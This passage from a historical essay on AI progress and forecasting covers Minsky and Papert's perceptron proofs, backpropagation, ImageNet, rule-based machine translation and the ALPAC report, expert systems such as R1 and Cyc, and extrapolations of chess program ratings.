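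Researchers knew all this well before 1969. In a 1961 review that Olazaran quotes, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and noted that networks with several layers could compute any logical function. Hawkins added that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron is more than a single unit because it has association units between the retina and the response. If one association unit fires when two particular points are both dark, it can serve as the hidden unit above, and the perceptron can easily compute exclusive-or on those two points. With no restrictions on the association units, a perceptron can compute anything, since a single association unit could compute the answer and pass it on.

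Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, therefore studied machines in which each association unit depends on only part of the retina. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points on which any one association unit depends. In the Mark 1, that number was at most 40. They allowed any number of association units and any values for the weights, whether or not a learning rule could find them.

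Their result on parity concerns the question of whether the number of dark points is odd or even. They proved that at least one association unit must depend on every point of the retina. The proof runs roughly as follows. Parity depends only on how many points are dark, which we can call m, and not on which ones. So if some set of weights works, averaging it over all rearrangements of the retina gives another set that works, and the total reaching the response unit then depends only on m. An association unit that checks whether k particular points are all dark contributes, after averaging, a term proportional to

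m(m − 1)(m − 2)…(m − k + 1)

which is a polynomial in m of degree k. Any association unit that depends on at most k points can be rewritten as a sum of such checks, so the whole total is a polynomial of degree k or less. On a retina of N points it must be below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it again when m is 2, and so on up to N. It crosses the threshold N times, and a polynomial can do that only if its degree is at least N. For the Mark 1's retina, some unit would have had to take in all 400 points.

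The other well-known result concerns connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof is easiest for perceptrons whose association units each see only a small circular patch. It uses a figure with three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate and the figure is in two pieces. If both go down, the top bar is separate instead. If one goes up and the other goes down, all three bars are joined.

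No association unit receives input from both ends. Moving the left link from up to down therefore changes the response unit's total by some amount a, regardless of the right link's position, and moving the right link changes it by some amount b. When both links are up, the total must be below the threshold. Moving either link down joins the figure, so a and b must each be large enough to lift the total over the threshold. Moving both links down adds both a and b, which raises the total further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the ends of the bars as the two inputs.

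Minsky and Papert extended the result to association units that depend on a limited number of points anywhere on the retina. The number of points required grows with the size of the retina, and is many hundreds for a retina of 100 by 100 points. An ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. For one, it can count the dark points one by one. For the other, it can start at one dark point and keep marking dark neighbours until none are left.

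H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that readers could hardly tell apart by eye. Block argued that failing at parity mattered little if the goal was human perception. His argument is good for parity but weaker for connectedness, since Rosenblatt had named distinguishing a figure from its background as one of his worst difficulties.

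### What they only conjectured

None of these theorems applied to networks with several layers of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert's view of those networks was an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and said that somebody might yet discover a powerful learning theorem for such machines. They were less guarded in a 1971 report to the agencies that funded them. They wrote that almost nothing was known about networks with hidden layers, but that they believed these could do little more than a low-order perceptron.

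This was wrong about what such networks can compute. A network can compute parity with one hidden unit for each retina point. Each hidden unit is connected to every point, and the thresholds are set so that the first unit fires if at least one point is dark, the second if at least two are, and so on. If m points are dark, the first m units fire. The units' connections to the output have weights +1, −1, +1, −1 in turn, so the total is 1 when m is odd and 0 when it is even. Minsky and Papert's theorem still holds, because each hidden unit receives a signal from every point, but the units themselves are very simple.

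They had stronger reasons to doubt that anyone could train such a network. Rosenblatt had not managed it, and neither had the two other main groups, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University and one at the Stanford Research Institute. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Rosenblatt's rule needs a correct answer for each unit it adjusts, and the training data doesn't provide one for hidden units. Trial and error doesn't help much either, because a unit with a sharp threshold usually gives exactly the same output after a small change to its weights, so there is no way to tell whether the change was an improvement.

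O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls the conjecture the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, since its authors labelled it as intuition and asked others to test it. The larger mistake was to read the book as though it had proved the conjecture.

### How far the book caused the fall in funding

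The Open University notes that funding cuts hit almost all AI research paid for by the American government, although people often credit *Perceptrons* with ending the generous funding for perceptrons. Minsky took some credit himself, telling an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before the book and that it "put a stop to those". In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted that there was some hostility behind the work, and that it was partly meant to stop money and effort going into misleading applications of neural networks.

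Neural network research was already in crisis by the mid-1960s, according to Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved. *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, so the book alone does not explain the field's decline. Widrow's group turned to adaptive antennas and telephone equipment around 1965 or 1966, after failing to train networks with several layers. The Stanford Research Institute group ran short of money at about the same time, hired one of Minsky's former students and started building a robot controlled by conventional programs. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that Rosenblatt had been unable to attract larger grants well before the book came out. Denicoff's office gave grants of about $40,000 to $50,000, while DARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. A colleague at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining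 funding.

But Minsky had published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961 and argued with Rosenblatt at conferences, so he could have influenced the decline before he and Papert published their book in 1969. Olazaran calls the book the final push. He thinks the broad reading of it prevailed partly because it let researchers in symbolic AI, who tried to build intelligence from explicit rules and search, say that their approach had no serious rival. Stephen Grossberg, who kept working on neural networks through the 1970s and taught at MIT alongside Minsky and Papert, remembered political hostility and a dampening effect on everyone in the field.

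Most plausibly, the book did little to make the main groups leave the field, since two of the three had already left, but it did a good deal to discourage others from entering. Rosenblatt, the obvious person to answer it, died in a sailing accident in July 1971.

### Training the hidden layers

The method that eventually worked is called backpropagation. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, usually

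σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the unit's total input, including an adjustable constant that does the work of the threshold. The output now slides from 0 to 1 instead of jumping, so every small change in a weight makes a small change in the answer, and calculus gives its direction and size.

For an output unit with output o and correct answer t, the error signal is

δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o)

The factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the curve. A hidden unit has no correct answer of its own, but it affects the output through a connection of known weight, w, and can take a share of the output's error in proportion to it. If the hidden unit's output is h, its error signal is

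δ(hidden) = h(1 − h) × w × δ

With several output units, a hidden unit's error signal is the sum of its shares from each. Each weight then changes by η times the error signal of the unit it leads into times the signal it carries, which is Rosenblatt's rule with a slope added. If the output is 0.6 and should be 1, δ is 0.4 (the error) × 0.24 (the slope) = 0.096. A hidden unit with output 0.5 and a weight of 2 to that output unit gets an error signal of 0.25 × 2 × 0.096 = 0.048, so its output should rise. If the weight were −2, the error signal would be −0.048 and the hidden unit's output should fall. In a deeper network, the same calculation passes the error back from each layer to the one before.

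In 1960, Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff introduced a learning rule that measured the error before the threshold and corrected the weights in proportion to it. Olazaran describes backpropagation as a generalisation of that rule. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general mathematics of backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 thesis at Harvard, but few people working on neural networks noticed. The method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained with it learned useful hidden units by themselves. Their examples included exclusive-or and parity, and on parity their network learned the counting arrangement described above.

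Backpropagation has no equivalent of Rosenblatt's theorem. It can settle on weights that are better only than their close neighbours, and nobody could guarantee in advance that it would solve a given problem. Minsky and Papert had suggested that a powerful convergence theorem might rescue networks with several layers, but researchers got useful results without one. In the expanded 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert argued that little of significance had changed since 1969 and that this kind of training would fail on large problems.

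### From handwritten digits to photographs

The following year Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from mail that had passed through the Buffalo post office. The network had 9,760 adjustable weights and learned from 7,291 digits in about three days on a workstation. It misread 5 per cent of the digits it had not seen before. It could also handle shapes that move around the retina, because groups of hidden units used the same weights at every position in the image. When the network learned to detect a stroke in one place, it could detect that stroke everywhere.

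Larger networks were much harder to train. The slope of the smooth curve is never more than a quarter, so unless large weights compensate, the error signal shrinks at least fourfold with each layer it passes back through. After five layers, less than a thousandth is left, and the earliest layers hardly learn. Large networks also need many examples to avoid memorising their training data, and few collections of labelled images were big enough. Through the 1990s and most of the 2000s, other learning methods often did as well or better on the available data, and many researchers lost interest in neural networks for a second time.

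In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of internet photographs that online workers had sorted into categories. Its annual competition gave entrants about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with eight layers and 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's. They trained it by backpropagation for five to six days on two video-game graphics chips. In most of the network they replaced the smooth curve with a simpler function whose slope is 1 whenever a unit is active, which kept the error signal from fading. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images. The next best entry, which used other methods, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent. Within a few years almost everyone working on image recognition had switched to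 neural networks.

The single-layer perceptron faced a barrier, because with association units of limited view it could not reach the target however long anyone trained it. Neural networks as a whole faced a delay of several decades. Outsiders in the late 1960s would have found the two cases hard to distinguish, since results had stopped improving, the best groups were leaving and a respected book explained why. A careful reader could still have seen that the theorems applied only to networks with one adjustable layer, and that Hawkins had already reported that more layers removed the limit on what a network could compute. But nothing in the book would have let that reader predict when a training method would be found.

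An earlier discovery of backpropagation would have brought some targets forward more than others. The fastest computer of 1969, the CDC 7600, could do roughly ten million calculations a second, several times more than the workstation that LeCun's team used twenty years later. With backpropagation and a set of digitised envelopes, somebody could probably have trained a digit reader around the time *Perceptrons* appeared. But training the 2012 network took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The IBM 704 that Rosenblatt used for his demonstration did about 12,000 a second and would have needed more than a million years.

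## Knowledge that could not be written down by hand: translation, expert systems and Cyc

While neural networks were out of favour, many AI researchers tried to give computers knowledge by writing it down. Lighthill had treated DENDRAL's dependence on detailed chemistry as a limitation. Edward Feigenbaum, one of its developers, concluded instead that programs would become useful in one field after another if people wrote down enough of what experts know. Machine translation researchers had worked in much the same way since the early 1950s, with dictionaries and grammar rules.

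### Rules, exceptions and brittleness

Programmers kept the knowledge separate from the program that applied it. The knowledge was a list of facts and rules, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The program, called an inference engine, looked for rules whose conditions matched the case and added their conclusions to the facts, which could make further rules match.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues wrote at Stanford in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to advise doctors on serious infections. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists judged 65 per cent of its treatments acceptable. The five Stanford specialists who took the same test scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent.

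Most rules about the everyday world have exceptions. "Birds fly" fails for penguins, chicks and birds with broken wings. In 1980 McCarthy illustrated the problem with the missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about crossing a river by boat. Somebody trying to solve it could suggest walking upstream to a bridge or, if told there isn't one, ask whether the boat leaks or has oars. People know without being told to ignore these possibilities, but a programmer cannot list them all.

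Writing rules for rare cases also takes most of the labour. Suppose a subject contains a million situations that each need their own rule, and that the second most common arises half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. The most common 56,000 situations then account for 80 per cent of cases. Covering the other 20 per cent takes about 944,000 more rules, or 17 times as many.

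Rules also interact. If one rule recommends a drug and another forbids it, somebody has to decide which takes priority. Adding a new rule can also cause errors in cases the system used to get right.

A program of this kind can fail abruptly outside its subject. McCarthy pointed out that if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before then. *Common Sense Reasoning*, an account of a later project, describes a program with many rules about skin diseases. Such a program might diagnose measles in a rusty car with reddish spots, because nobody had thought to tell it that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

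### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but extremely difficult to program the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things well without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

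Doctors learn much of medicine in words, from books and teachers, so they can repeat it to a programmer who is writing rules. But nobody learns in words that a toy box will not fit inside a fountain pen, and no specialist would think to mention it. A researcher who had captured a specialist's knowledge in a few hundred rules could easily believe that the hardest part was over, even though this everyday knowledge was still missing.

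Moravec's paradox is a rough pattern with plenty of exceptions. For example, adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers. The pattern also depends on the approach. When a program learns from examples, the difficulty of a task depends largely on how many examples there are, which is why recognising photographs became much easier after ImageNet.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

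On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 printed them in English. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the system had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings and just six rules. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University had organised the work, and his colleague Paul Garvin did the linguistic work.

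The rules relied on code numbers in the dictionary. The Russian preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of". Its code, 141, made the machine look back for a word coded 241 or 242. The word *nauka*, "science", had the code 242, so the machine chose "of" and printed "science of". For the stem *ugl-*, which can mean "coal" or "angle", the machine used the ending to choose the meaning.

Most of the sixty or so sentences were short statements about chemistry, and the translations were good. But Dostert and Garvin had chosen the sentences as well as the rules, so the machine never had to translate a word or construction they had not prepared for.

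Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might be translating in important subject areas of several languages. He also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only 17 times as many rules, so he was assuming that most new words would follow existing rules. But he called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights, and warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. IBM reported in its press release that this small piece of translation had needed two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. According to Hutchins, very few reporters repeated that comparison.

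### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel, the logician who named the first-step fallacy, became the first full-time researcher in machine translation in 1951. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, tried to show that the field's main goal was out of reach. He imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or a playpen, because most languages have different words for them.

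The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only of intelligent readers. John's story doesn't mention the size of anything, so readers choose the playpen because they already know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Associations between words would not solve the problem either. A program that had learned to connect "pen" with "inkstand" would correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

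Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that somebody could give the machine this knowledge. He thought the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People who know that a room contains eight chairs also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. They infer these facts when needed rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences on the same occasions.

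He conceded that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occurred at all, a person would have to check everything the machine produced. He therefore recommended building partly automatic systems straight away and planning for a human editor.

Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers felt closer to the goal than they were. A 20-word Russian sentence may have tens of thousands of possible English versions if many of its words have several translations. A program that settles all but four words, leaving three choices for each, reduces the total to 3^4 = 81. It seems to have eliminated more than 99 per cent of the problem, but its methods cannot settle the remaining four words. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times as much effort as the rest, and a few per cent to be impossible with any conceivable effort.

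In the *Times Literary Supplement*, Bar-Hillel (1962) reported that some researchers thought the field had reached an impasse and needed "a radical change in the whole approach". They were right about the methods of the time. In the same passage, he said that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator, but his argument about hand-written programs did not support such a broad conclusion.

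### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the American agencies funding translation research asked for an independent review. John Pierce chaired the resulting Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). By then the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years. ALPAC (1966) concluded that no computer had yet produced a useful translation of general scientific text without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so.

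The committee printed recent output from four systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology. One gave "onion/bow" because a single Russian word means both. Another translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and a third translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". The committee noted that the sentences from the 1954 demonstration were more readable. Ten years of work had made the systems far more general, but the demonstration had given a false idea of how well they would translate unselected text.

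ALPAC also cited a study in which people who read raw machine translations of physics papers worked 21 per cent more slowly than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. After human editing, the differences fell to 11 and 13 per cent. But editing removed most of the savings. The Air Force's machine-aided system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 for contract translators.

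There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC therefore recommended research on linguistics and on tools for human translators. It had evidence that such tools worked, since translators at a German military agency took 66 per cent longer without a computer-made glossary than with one.

Much of this argument concerned cost and demand in the 1960s, and only part concerned what machines could ever do. The committee considered a sudden success possible but very unlikely. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who thought that machines would have to understand what they translated. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said people could only guess how soon researchers would acquire the basic knowledge it required.

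Readers outside the field took the report as a judgment on the goal of machine translation itself. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found few American institutions still working on it. The effect went beyond translation because most of the money for research on computers and language had gone to full-scale translation systems (Hutchins, 1996).

### Translation without an encyclopedia

Rule-based translation survived where people used it for easier tasks. From 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and a few kinds of sentence. General systems improved slowly, as programmers added words and rules.

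In the late 1980s a group at IBM that had worked on speech recognition tried to do without hand-written rules. They collected about 1.8 million pairs of matching sentences from the records of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. To translate a French sentence F, their program looked for the English sentence E with the highest value of

P(E) × P(F | E)

The program estimated P(E), the probability of E as a piece of English, by counting sequences of words. It estimated P(F | E), the probability that a translator would turn E into F, from the matching pairs.

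The program learned which words matched without being told. If it has only two pairs, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower", it starts by treating every match within a pair as equally likely. But "la" appears with "the" in both pairs, so after one round of counting the program gives "la" a probability of 1/2 as the translation of "the", against 1/4 each for "maison" and "fleur". It then counts again, using these probabilities as weights. "Maison" is now twice as likely to go with "house" as with "the", so it counts less towards "the", and the probability of "la" rises to 0.6. With more rounds it approaches 1.

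In a small test in 1990, the IBM program translated 35 of 73 sentences acceptably. Bar-Hillel's survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), to which he had attached his "box in the pen" argument, included a section against the "overestimation of statistics". His objection applied to the IBM program, which counted short runs of words and had no way to compare the sizes of a box and a pen. But the program improved whenever its developers gave it more text, and adding text cost much less than writing rules. Google launched a free statistical translation service in 2006.

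From 2014, researchers trained neural networks to translate whole sentences. These networks represent each word as a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention adjusts each list using the lists for the other words, and gives more weight to words training has shown to be relevant. "Pen" therefore gets different numbers in a story about a toy box than in one about a letter. When Google switched to neural networks in 2016, it reported about 60 per cent fewer errors on several major language pairs.

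In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare whole articles instead of single sentences, and the translators clearly preferred the human versions. The remaining errors often showed up only across sentences, such as a name translated in two different ways. Language models, which can take in a whole document, have since reduced these errors. Fully automatic translation of ordinary text in widely used languages is now good enough that most people read it unedited. Publishers and courts still pay people to check it, much as Bar-Hillel recommended.

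Machines now usually get sentences like his right. A standard test uses sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two things, and a reader needs everyday knowledge to tell which. In a 2016 competition, the best program chose correctly 58 per cent of the time. By 2019, a neural network scored 90 per cent on the best-known set of 273 sentences. Researchers then wrote about 44,000 problems that were harder to guess from word associations. People score 94 per cent on these, and GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored 87.5 per cent.

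Nobody wrote the encyclopedia or the scheme for drawing inferences that Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need. He was right that the words around "pen" do not show which meaning is intended, but he considered only two sources for that information, the document itself and a store of facts people had prepared. Neural networks learned to make the distinction from billions of words of other text. Few writers state how big a playpen is, but many describe what people put into one, and a network that predicts such sentences well has to reflect roughly what fits.

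### Expert systems in business

R1, the best-known commercial expert system, configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX machines as lists of parts, and its staff had to check that each order was complete and decide where every board and cable would go. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 to do this, and Digital began using it in January 1980. Unlike the early theorem provers, R1 did very little searching, because its rules determined what to do next at almost every step. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, and estimates of the yearly savings ranged from $25 million to $40 million.

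R1 had about 770 rules in 1980 and 6,200 in 1987. Any two rules might interact, so the number of pairs to consider rose from about 300,000 to 19 million. Digital also kept changing its products, so its engineers had to change about half the rules every year. They eventually rebuilt the program in a more structured form because it had become too hard to tell how changing one rule would affect the others.

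R1 was still a success. Digital had designed the parts itself, so most of the knowledge was already in manuals or known to its employees, and handling a customer's order required no everyday knowledge of the world. Companies that tried to copy R1 in less orderly fields often found that their systems cost more to maintain than they saved. In the late 1980s many gave up, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Sellers had mostly promised programs for narrow jobs, such as approving loans or diagnosing faults in machinery, so their disappointed customers learned something about the cost of maintaining rules but very little about when human-level AI would arrive.

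Japan's Fifth Generation project was more ambitious. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the ten-year programme in 1982 and spent about $400 million on it. Its researchers planned to build computers with many processors that would make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, when existing machines managed at most about 100,000. They hoped these computers would run programs that could converse in ordinary language and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy.

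By 1992 the engineers had built machines that reached the lower end of their forecast range for inference speed, but they had no programs that could hold such conversations. Faster inference could not supply the knowledge that conversation and translation required. The hardware did not sell, because ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers needed a special one. The ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

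### Cyc

American companies responded to the Japanese project by founding a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In 1984 it hired Douglas Lenat, who had written AM, to write down common sense. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that expert systems were brittle because they had nothing to fall back on. A doctor who has run out of medical ideas can use common sense or borrow an idea from another field, such as treating a disease as an enemy to contain. They planned to spend ten years giving a program, Cyc, enough general knowledge to do the same.

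Lenat thought the hope that machines would learn common sense by reading was circular, because a program needs common sense to understand what it reads. In his progress report *CYC*, Lenat (1995) said that statistics could not resolve the ambiguity in "The box is in the pen." His solution was to write about a million statements by hand, so that Cyc could then learn the rest by reading. The statements included facts that writers leave out because every reader knows them, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

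The team ran into the usual difficulties with exceptions and interactions. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, yet the nose is hidden in the dark and the heart is visible during heart surgery. The team first gave each statement a number for how certain it was, but dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and the results became unmanageable. They switched to treating each statement as true by default within a stated context, such as a wedding or a camping trip, and had the program weigh arguments for and against a conclusion.

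Lenat's forecasts moved as the work went on.

| Year | What Lenat expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | The team would encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 | It turned to the unstated knowledge behind the articles instead |
| 1990 | Cyc would know enough by 1995 to learn mainly by reading | People were still entering most of the knowledge |
| 1995 | Cyc would begin to learn by reading and discovery within ten years | It did not learn this way on any large scale |
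| 2001 | Cyc would hold 100 million statements by 2007 and know everything humanity knows by 2011 | It had about 30 million statements in the early 2020s |

Cyc's budget is better evidence that it faced a barrier than the missed dates in the table, since a project can miss its dates just by being slow. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. Liu, who wrote a long history of the project, puts the totals after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The rule counts are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes many simple facts. But Lenat got all the labour he asked for, his team wrote far more than he had thought necessary, and Cyc still could not learn by itself.

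Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained a rule that people who sit together know each other. An ordinary database would miss this sensible inference, but a conventional expert system could make it if somebody had added the rule. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, published few results on public tests that would let outsiders judge how much Cyc's millions of other statements helped.

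Cyc's defenders make a narrower case than Lenat did in 2001. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (Cycorp, 2021) argues that machine learning finds correlations instead of causes, needs large amounts of data and cannot explain its results, whereas Cyc can show each step of its reasoning. The last point is the strongest, since a person can check a chain of written rules line by line. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit rules, writes in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that Lenat was the first to try really hard to make the symbolic approach work. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram also writes admiringly in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), but he calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" whose main result was to show the need to go beyond logic.

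In 2023, shortly before he died, Lenat wrote a paper with Marcus that proposed joining Cyc to language models. The models would help write new rules for Cyc, and Cyc would check the models' answers for errors. Lenat and Marcus did not report an experiment in which this made a language model more accurate. The proposal reversed the order of Lenat's original plan, in which people had to write down common sense before a machine could learn from text.

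## Steady progress with the wrong date: chess and computing power

Computer chess is the clearest case of a delay. The approach worked, and programs improved fairly steadily for decades, but Simon's date of 1967 was thirty years too early. His forecast included the exception "unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in Conversable Economist). The chess authorities did keep computers out of the title contest, so people usually judge the forecast by the May 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5.

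### How a chess program looks ahead

Shannon described the basic method in 1950. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth, measured in plies (moves by one side). It scores every position at the end of the search, mainly by counting pieces, and then works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. A typical position offers about 38 moves (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*), so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 38. This is the same combinatorial explosion that stopped the early theorem provers.

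A technique called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work and, unlike a heuristic, never discards the best move that a full search to the same depth would find. Suppose the program has found that move A will leave it three points ahead if the opponent replies as well as possible. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it only two points ahead. The opponent can choose that reply or a stronger one, so B is worth at most two points, and the program can reject it without examining the other 37 replies.

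Regan shows in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that if the program happens to try the strongest moves first, the number of positions it must examine at depth d falls from 38^d to roughly 38^(d/2), or about 6^d. The same computer can therefore look about twice as far ahead. Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, examined 180,000 positions a second, or about 32 million in a three-minute turn. That is enough to search four plies if each ply multiplies the number of positions by 38, but nine if each multiplies it by six.

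The work still grows exponentially, but more slowly. A computer needs to be six times faster to search one ply deeper, which takes about five years if speed doubles every two years. In the 1970s programmers found that each extra ply added about 200 points to a program's rating. Exponential growth in speed should therefore have raised ratings steadily, by about 39 points a year.

Early on, most chess programmers, including Simon and Newell, wanted machines to choose moves much as people do. The finding about search depth led programmers to compete for the fastest computers instead, and then to build special chips.

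### What the ratings would have predicted

Chess ratings rise and fall with results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent of the points between them. An average tournament player is rated about 1500, a master 2200 and a grandmaster at least 2500. Bobby Fischer's 2785 was the highest rating anyone had reached before Kasparov.

| Year | Program | Positions per second | Depth in plies | Rating |
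| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1967 | Mac Hack | about 10 | up to 5, selected moves only | 1523 |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x | about 5,000 | 7 | 2000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 180,000 | 8 to 9 | 2200 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 750,000 | about 10 | 2552 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 200 million | 13 to 14 | about 2700 to 2850 |

The ratings from 1979 to 1990 come from Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought. Mac Hack's rating comes from ChessBase, and its speed comes from *MacHack Attack*. The speeds and depths for 1979 and 1983 come from *a short history of computer chess*, and those for Deep Blue come from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Deep Blue played too few games for a reliable rating. Moravec's chart puts it at 2700 to 2750, and Regan estimates 2850, give or take 190, based on the quality of its moves in 1997.

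A straight line drawn in 1979 from Mac Hack's rating through that of the latest program would have risen by 40 points a year and reached Fischer's rating of 2785 in 1999. A line updated with the latest program in 1983 would have reached it in 1997, and one updated in 1990 would have reached it in 1995.

The same method would have worked badly in 1967. Moravec rates a 1957 program at about 800, although AI Impacts could not find his source (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). A line from that program to Mac Hack rises 72 points a year and, when extended, reaches 2785 in about 1985. Programmers in that first decade were still getting machines to follow the rules and avoid simple blunders, and they could make those gains only once.

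The date also depends on what counts as beating the champion. AI Impacts found that a program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list. The lines drawn in 1979 and 1983 were almost exactly right for winning one match, but several years too early for being clearly stronger than any person.

Behind the steady line, two changes also roughly cancelled out. Each extra ply of search came to add fewer rating points, but ratings kept rising at the old rate because special chips made chess machines double in speed about every 14 months. Ken Thompson, who designed Belle with Joe Condon, had played the machine against copies of itself limited to shallower searches and found a gain of about 200 points per ply. Regan reports that when Thompson and Condon repeated the experiment at greater depths, the gains shrank beyond seven plies. Between 1979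 and 1997, speed rose 40,000-fold, enough for about six more plies, which matches the depths in the table, but ratings rose by only about 115 to 140 points per ply.

### Levy's bet and the experts of 1989

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish International Master, bet McCarthy and other AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1973, according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he wrote that he was tempted to think no program would become an International Master before the end of the century. He won the bet, and *Chess and Informatics* records that he beat Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5 in 1978, although he lost one game, the first a master had lost to a computer. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989, a result that *ComputerChess History* (Marsland and Schaeffer, 1990) treats as the end of an era. The line drawn in 1979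 reaches Levy's rating of 2380 at the end of 1988.

In 1986, Levy extrapolated from chess programs' ratings between 1967 and 1985 and got 1994 as the year a program would reach world champion strength, according to *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion among chess enthusiasts. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did the same in their 1995 textbook with ratings from 1965 onwards and got 1997, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020).

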